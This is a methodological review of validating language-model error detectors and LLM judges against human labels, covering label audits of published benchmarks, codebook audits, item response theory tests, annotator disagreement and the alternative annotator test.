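Reviewing only the disagreements and skipping the controls saves time and probably catches most of the wrong labels, but it can only raise the detector's agreement with the labels. Every overturned label turns an apparent mistake by the detector into a success, while cases where the detector agrees with a wrong label still count as successes because nobody rechecks them.

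Reviewing only the disagreements also misses errors that both the detector and the annotators overlooked. Suppose annotators overlooked 20 of the 30 errors that the example detector misses, and made no other mistakes. The detector and the labels then disagree on 100 responses, made up of 90 false alarms and 10 misses. A perfect review of all 100 would uphold every label and seem to confirm that the detector has a sensitivity of 70/80, or 88%.

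The 20 shared misses are among the 830 responses that the detector passed and people labelled sound. A reviewer who read 100 of those at random would find two or three shared misses on average, enough to show that they exist but too few to estimate their number precisely. The results from each group then need to be weighted by the group's size, as in the correction for verification bias.

Twenty controls are too few for this purpose. Li and colleagues overturned none of theirs, although the reviewer left two undecided. Both judges had matched the labels on 827 of the 990 items. By the rule of three, up to about 15% of those labels, or more than 100, could still be wrong.

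### When the labelling rule is at fault

A blind reviewer who applies an unclear rule may repeat the original confusion. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose auditing the rules as well as the labels. They study how language models sort political texts into categories by following a *codebook*, the written rules for assigning labels. Rules about what counts as an error can have the same defects as a codebook.

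In the audit, researchers first find the category with the worst scores, or the widest gap between precision and recall, and check which other categories the model confuses it with. They then read five to ten disputed documents for each pattern of confusion and compare them with the written rules.

| What the rules show | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| They clearly support the label | Model error | Improve the model |
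| They clearly support the model, or similar documents have different labels | Label problem | Recheck the labels |
| They are incomplete or contradictory, but the existing definition can settle the case | Defective rule | Reword the rule |
| They leave open a question that needs a new decision | Unsettled concept | Ask experts in the field |

Researchers reword a rule only if the same problem appears in most of the documents they read. They then test the new wording on other documents.

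In the first application, Llama 3.3 70B sorted news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. It identified only 46% of the reports that humans had labelled as government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li read some of the reports where the model and the human label disagreed, and found near-identical accounts of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses under two different labels. They recorded this as a label problem and did not change the rule, because no rewording could reproduce inconsistent labels.

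The model scored lowest on the category "other" because of flaws in the rules. They defined "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. They also counted any body found with marks of violence as an assassination, even if nothing showed that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li reworded both rules. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.19 for the gain. The average over all categories hardly changed, as expected from such a narrow change.

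The second application covered politicians' statements about European summits. One rule treated sentences with "must" or "should" as descriptive, while another allowed speakers to give credit for future actions. After a rewording, the F1 for statements that shared credit with others rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Trained coders using this codebook had reached an agreement of 0.78 (by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but independent coders who had only the published version reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably learned unwritten conventions in training, which a detector given only the written rules would also lack.

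A rewording can also raise one model's scores and lower another's. Tai and Li based one rewording on the mistakes of a second model, Gemma 4 31B. It raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average over all categories by 0.035.

The researchers see both the label and the model's answer while they decide on the cause, so the audit isn't blind. A higher F1 shows only that the model matches the old labels more closely. Having new people apply both versions of the rules would be a better test of whether the new wording is clearer.

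### Audits of published labels

People have now rechecked many published benchmarks, usually using models to select the items to check. In an early example, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined four language models and four prompts to relabel 640 items from four datasets. The task for each item is to judge whether a text is consistent with a source. The models' answers contradicted 18% to 39% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Two authors then judged the disputed items without seeing the labels or the models' answers.

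They concluded that between 6% and 21% of all the labels were wrong. These were between 28% and 62% of the labels that the models had contradicted, so in two or three of the four datasets a disagreement was more likely to be the models' mistake. A contradicted label was more likely to be wrong when the models were more confident, and where their confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The cases were hard for people too. The two experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.49 before they discussed the cases and 0.85 afterwards.

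With the corrected labels, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while the small model DeBERTa-v3 fell from second place to eighth out of nine. But Nahum and colleagues kept every label that matched the combined answer of four language models, including GPT-4, so corrections could only move labels towards that answer. The experts confirmed many label errors, so much of the gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

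#### Faulty questions and faulty keys

A benchmark question may be so unclear that no label can be right. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong in samples from 15 older benchmarks. Of about 3,000 questions from the 14 text-only benchmarks, they removed 310 as badly written and corrected the answers to 26. One problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics, mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, includes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A detector and an annotator can disagree about an answer to such a question without either having made a mistake.

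In Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answers were a larger part of the problem. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts check each question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts reviewed all the evidence. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Two teams then separately proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, and the final reviewers approved 1,143 revised versions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

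Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong keys. Defective answers were usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and by 10 points over the whole text-only set. The reviewers could see the models' attempts, so they may have found wrong keys most easily where a model already had the right answer.

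#### Labels that a model helped to write

Some "human" reference labels come partly from older models. In MedCalc-Bench, models calculate medical scores from patient notes. To produce the reference labels, GPT-4 extracted facts from each note and a program calculated the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found three types of mistake. GPT-4 sometimes extracted the wrong value, apparently confusing haemoglobin with albumin in one case. Some programs applied the scoring rule incorrectly. Some notes didn't fit the question, such as one about a patient with low blood sugar that was paired with a correction for high blood sugar.

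Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test labels five times from the note and the question alone. It gave sufficiently consistent results for 887. Of these, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases Gemini's answer was that the score could not be calculated from the note. If Gemini's consistent results are right, at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong.

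Three physicians then recalculated 50 scores, chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most. In most cases they worked without seeing either label. Their results matched the new labels 74% of the time and the originals 20%. Only one physician reviewed each case, and at least three cases matched neither label. The 20% is also weak evidence of how accurate the unreviewed original labels are, because the researchers picked the most suspicious ones for review.

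The wrong labels had lowered leading models' measured accuracy by 16 to 23 points compared with the new ones. They also made training less effective. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Late in training, the first copy agreed with the physicians on 38% of the 50 cases and the second on 52%. On related medical tests, the second copy scored only about one point higher.

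#### Finding wrong labels from many models' answers

If strong models contradict a label more often than weak ones do, the label is suspicious. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a statistical test, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, expresses the chance that a model's answer matches the label as

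*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones.

The test fits this curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If a hard question has a correct label, the strongest models tend to match it, and the curve with *d* = 1 fits better. The test flags a question when the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, because stronger models are then less likely to match the label.

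The test flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 81% of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. It judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. Since the test flags a question when strong models reject its label, this high precision partly measures how well strong models agree. Simply counting how many of the ten best models contradicted the label did nearly as well. The corresponding figures were 79% for the top 874 and 92% for the top 200.

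We can also use labels known to be wrong to spot a suspicious detector. The judge Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that the test had identified as wrong, while similar judges agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test.

### Why the share of wrong labels varies so much

The table puts the results side by side.

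| Audit | Disputed labels | Share judged wrong | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, JudgeBench | 84 | 2% (25% undecided) | One reviewer and an author |
| Li and colleagues, HaluEval | 36 | 78% | One reviewer and an author |
| Nahum and colleagues | All those the models contradicted | 28% to 62% | Two authors |
| Ye and colleagues | 50 of the most disputed | 80% | One physician per case |
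| Land and Bikel | 874 | 81%, including unclear questions | A language model |

Much of the variation comes from how accurate the labels are compared with the detector. If annotators mislabel a share *l* of responses, the detector misjudges a share *m*, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the label is wrong in the following share of disagreements:

*l*(1 − *m*) / (*l*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *l*)).

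The example detector misjudges 12% of responses. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the label is wrong in 28% of disagreements, and if only 1% are wrong, in 7%. If the detector misjudges only 2% of responses and 5% of the labels are wrong, the label is wrong in 72% of disagreements. A disagreement is therefore stronger evidence against the label when the detector is more accurate, provided that the detector's accuracy has been established on other material.

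This fits the two results from Li and colleagues. JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and test programs, and few of those labels were wrong. About 12% of the HaluEval labels were wrong, while GPT-6 was wrong on less than 2% of the answers after the labels were corrected.

How likely the label is to be wrong also depends on the direction of the disagreement. With 5% of labels wrong at random, the example detector passes about 69 responses that people labelled faulty, and the label is wrong in about 59% of those cases. It also flags about 89 responses that people labelled sound, but only 4% of those labels are wrong. If annotators mostly overlook errors, as they may in long proofs, wrong "faulty" labels become rare and wrong "sound" labels more common. A team can find out which pattern applies by reviewing a few disputes of each kind before deciding where to focus.

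The way disagreements were selected also raises the figures. Ye and colleagues chose the most extreme disagreements, and Nahum and colleagues found more wrong labels where the models were more confident. The last two rows of the table therefore can't be applied to ordinary disagreements. The studies also define wrong labels differently. Land and Bikel include questions with no clear answer in their 81%, while Li and colleagues don't count undecided cases as wrong labels. Some of those cases may have several defensible labels, which calls for a different kind of validation.

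Agreement among models doesn't settle a dispute either. On JudgeBench, JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted 15 labels, but the reviewer agreed with them on only one. Vendrow and colleagues describe a sentence in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested answered that "it" meant the pen, although the label, "the coffee", was plainly right. They also found that on some questions asking which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Replacing labels by the models' majority vote would have made these labels worse.

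Models can also agree with a wrong label. Vendrow and colleagues point out that their counts are lower bounds because nobody inspected the questions that every model answered as the key did. The statistical test has the same gap, because Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions to which every text-writing model gave the same answer. Identical answers contain no information about how ability affects agreement. The models matched the label on most of these questions, and people would have to reread a random sample of them to find out how many of those labels are wrong.

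## How is a detector validated when qualified people disagree?

Careful experts can defend different labels for some responses. For example, one mathematician may call a skipped step in a proof a gap, while another calls it routine. An audit can correct label errors, but rechecking cannot remove this *label variation*, so a fair test has to compare the detector with the range of expert labels instead of a single correct one. Evaluators must first separate the variation from carelessness, because both appear as disagreement.

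### Telling a mistake from a defensible label

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this by having annotators judge their own reasons. The task, which Kohli also gave to nine judges, was to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from a collection that earlier annotators had often disagreed about. They could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names and decided whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own reason.

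In one pair, the first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility". According to the second, these students will be delighted to see how sad it is.

| Label | Reason | Its author, later | Other annotators who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | "Savor" implies delight | Accepts | 1 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text doesn't make clear whether they will be delighted | Rejects | 2 of 3 |
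| Neutral | They may be delighted or tortured | Accepts | 1 of 3 |
| Contradicts | "Savor" means to understand, not to enjoy | Rejects | 0 of 3 |

"Implies" and "neutral" are both valid labels because at least one author still defends each of them, while "contradicts" is an error. A model that answers "implies" or "neutral" should therefore lose no marks. For an error detector, the labels would be "error" and "no error", though Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the procedure only on sentence pairs.

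The annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, so 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) counted as errors. The pairs still averaged 1.5 labels each, down from 1.76, so much of the disagreement was real variation. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes per pair for all four combined.

The rule depends on annotators admitting their mistakes. A stubborn annotator can keep a label that nobody else accepts, and an unsure one can withdraw a label that others would defend. In another pair, an annotator withdrew "contradicts" even though two of the other three accepted the reason for it. If a majority of the other annotators decided instead, 642 labels would remain rather than 749, and the example above would keep only "neutral".

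*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. Four open models wrote reasons for the possible labels and then scored them from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its reasons scored below a threshold. The models produced reasons for all three labels of nearly every pair, so separating good labels from bad ones depended almost entirely on the scoring.

When Zuo and colleagues ranked the human labels by how suspicious the scores made them look, even the best setup did only moderately well, with an average precision of 26.8 out of 100 against the errors that people had identified. A random ranking scores 14.7, and 10 of the 12 setups scored below 19. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had reached 31.3 by scoring the reasons that people wrote, and a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments had reached 46.5.

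A second comparison favoured the language models over people. Zuo and colleagues deleted suspected errors from the human labels, then trained two small models on the rest to predict how 100 crowd workers had labelled other pairs. Deleting the labels that people had flagged lowered F1 for one small model from 0.584 to 0.550, while deleting those that the language models had flagged raised it to between 0.586 and 0.642. The other small model showed the same pattern. But in 23 of the 24 tests, deleting the labels flagged by the language models made the predicted split between labels match the crowd's slightly less well than deleting nothing. Crowd workers also make mistakes, so a label that is wrong can still help to predict their answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the language models find errors better than people do.

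One shortcut is to show annotators each of the judge's verdicts they disagreed with, along with the judge's reason, and ask whether the verdict is acceptable. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators accepted many such verdicts. The paper warns against treating this as independent agreement, since the annotators had just read the judge's reasoning.

### When one reader would accept either answer

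A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If 60% of qualified readers would call a skipped step an error, 65% of three-person panels would label it "error" and 35% "no error". A detector's verdict on that step would count as right or wrong depending on who was on the panel.

A majority label hides experts who find both answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such experts have to choose one. Suppose 40% of experts accept only "error" for some proof, 30% accept only "no error", and 30% accept either. If the last group all choose "no error", 40% of the experts flag the proof and the majority passes it. If they all choose "error", 70% flag it. A detector that assesses the proof exactly as the experts do, but resolves doubtful cases the other way, will contradict the majority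 label.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters are forced to choose one answer, their choices aren't enough to determine which answers they would have accepted, unless the rules settle every such case. They tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency and toxicity, and compared ways of choosing among them. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse in later use than those chosen by the researchers' method. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last on forced-choice agreement, although Mistral Small was the best by the researchers' measure.

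The estimated size of this effect depends partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied that assumption over the wide range they had measured in models, though nobody has shown that people vary as much. When models judged the fluency of summaries, those that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

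They make four recommendations:

1. Write rules that settle doubtful cases, or add a "maybe" option and define when to use it.
2. Where that isn't possible, let people and the judge select every answer they consider reasonable. In the proof example, 70% of experts would accept "error" and 60% "no error". The judge's score is the squared difference between its shares and theirs, averaged over responses.
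3. If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of answer for a small subset and use it to convert the rest. In the experiments, 100 responses were enough to do almost as well as having both kinds for everything.
4. If only forced choices are available, compare how often people and the judge choose each answer, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ *h* log(*h*/*j*), where *h* is the share of people who choose an answer and *j* the judge's share.

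In the simulations, the last option did nearly as well as the second as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Selecting every reasonable answer takes more thought than choosing one, so it may cost more.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Studies often report that a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The comparison is usually unfair, because researchers compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, but compare each person with other individuals. Pooling cancels out some of the noise in individual ratings. If half of the variation in each person's ratings is noise, two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.50, but each person's ratings have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of five others. A judge as noisy as a person would also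 have a correlation of about 0.65 with that average, and so would seem to agree with people better than they agree with one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses three software benchmarks with a fairer baseline, comparing each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for the best judge in each original study.

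| Material | Judge and pooled label | Person and person | Person and pooled rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: is the reason for the change clear? | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The most disputed half of these | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Java code summaries: is the content adequate? (most disputed 4%) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The judge beats the agreement between individuals in every row. Against the fairer baseline, it falls behind in the first and third rows, although the gap in the third could be due to chance. Its lead in the second row is no longer statistically significant.

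The last row has a different explanation. The researchers chose these summaries because the raters disagreed about them, which guarantees low agreement among the raters, but the judge had no part in the selection. To measure this effect, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and used only the other two to choose the disputed summaries. That rater appeared to beat the others by 0.48, more than GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries, so the judge's lead is not evidence of superhuman skill.

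Newer models did not do consistently better. On the reasons for code changes, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below both the person's 0.78 and the older GPT-4's 0.75. All these tasks ask for ratings of quality, which depend more on taste than finding errors does. But pooling labels had a similar effect in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which re-ran text-coding studies with three human coders. Using the coders' majority vote instead of their individual labels raised the models' average alpha by 0.08.

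### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea of leaving one person out into a yes-or-no decision about whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items. For yes-or-no labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
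2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person left out.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
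5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The choice of ε can decide the outcome, so the team should fix it before seeing the results. Suppose that, on 100 responses, the judge does better than one annotator on 12, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of responses, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With ε at 0.2 the judge wins easily (*p* is below 0.001), but with ε at 0.1 it doesn't (*p* is about 0.09). A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

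Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones and passed on eight of the datasets. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped on most datasets, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining models did not bring similar gains. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging each judge's share from step 3 over all annotators. The number of wins is too coarse for this, since with three annotators it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

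The original test is designed for datasets in which the same people labelled every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not need this. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks that agreement is not meaningfully lower than among the human labels alone. About 100 items are often enough.

Passing either test doesn't show that a judge is accurate. If the annotators share a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot will agree closely with them. A judge can also pass while performing worse than the best expert, since it has to beat only half of the experts. Another group of people might set a different standard. *Whose Gold?* (2026) argues that different pools of annotators often disagree about individual items, even when a small leaderboard looks the same with either pool.

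A more basic problem for error detectors is that a program that never flags anything can pass the test when errors are rare. Suppose one response in ten is faulty, and each of three readers catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound responses. The program does worse than a given reader on about 5.1% of responses, where all three readers flag the response, and better on about 4.4%, where only that reader does. It ties on the rest. With 100 responses and ε at 0.1, the program would usually pass. A team validating a detector would need to use the modification for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues discuss, or report sensitivity separately.

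### When people disagree about where the error is

Readers can agree that a response is faulty and still mark the error in different places. If a proof relies on a fact it never proves, one reader may mark the step where the fact should have appeared, and another may mark the step that uses it.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, measured how far annotators disagreed about errors in one-sentence highlights that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Two crowd workers marked the errors in each of 496 highlights. Even when any overlap counted as a match, the F1 between the two workers' marks was only 0.28 for short descriptions and 0.34 for long ones. When the type of error also had to match, F1 fell to 0.11 and 0.20.

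Much of this variation came from carelessness rather than defensible disagreement. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts in the field who examined 20 marks of each type found no error in slightly over half of them. Asking the workers for reasons and showing them those reasons again later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, might have removed many of these mistaken marks.

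Such low agreement is also a poor measure of a detector's quality. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, yet on the short descriptions its F1 against one set of human marks was 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 between the two human sets. Whether an expert would defend the places a detector marks is a better test than how much they overlap with one person's marks.

### Restricting the test or modelling the spread

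One way to handle disagreement is to validate the detector only on errors that people can settle using fixed criteria, as Kamoi and colleagues did in choosing tasks for ReaLMistake. Another is to keep only the labels that people agree on. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how models refine scientific hypotheses, counts an error only if two human raters flag it independently.

Counting only the errors that both readers flag makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but can discard many real errors. If two readers each catch 70% of the real errors independently, they both flag only 49% of them. A detector that finds any of the rest will appear to raise false alarms. Dropping the disputed responses avoids that but may leave few to test on. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

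He and colleagues propose a gentler version, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, which gives more weight to items on which people agree. For example, when people rated whether commit messages made the reason for a change clear, the half they disagreed on most got 17% of the weight. The method drops an item only if people's ratings are no closer to each other than to random ratings, which excluded between 4% and 34% of the items, depending on the material. A judge that scores at random gets 0, and one that is as close to people's ratings as they are to each other gets 1. A judge can get more than 1 where people agree poorly, as on code readability, but this doesn't mean that it is better than people.

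The alternative is to keep the experts' disagreement and test whether the detector predicts it. If 30% of experts would fault a proof, a good detector should give it a score near 0.3. Asking the detector the same yes-or-no question many times and averaging the answers may not produce such a score, since the judges Zhang and Martinez tested mostly gave the same verdict every time. The detector may need to estimate directly what share of experts would fault the proof.

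Estimating what share of all experts would flag a response takes many labels. If three of five experts flag it, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 23% to 88%. Collecting five labels per response instead of one also means covering a fifth as many responses for the same money. A small pilot can show whether the expense is worthwhile. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a short human annotation test to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the task itself and how much from avoidable mistakes. If most of it is avoidable, better instructions and training will help more than extra labels.

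Predicting the spread of expert judgments also lets the detector's users decide how to handle disputed cases, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. A journal might want a referee to look at any proof that three experts in ten would fault, while a team searching for a rare discovery might discard only the proofs that nearly all experts would fault.
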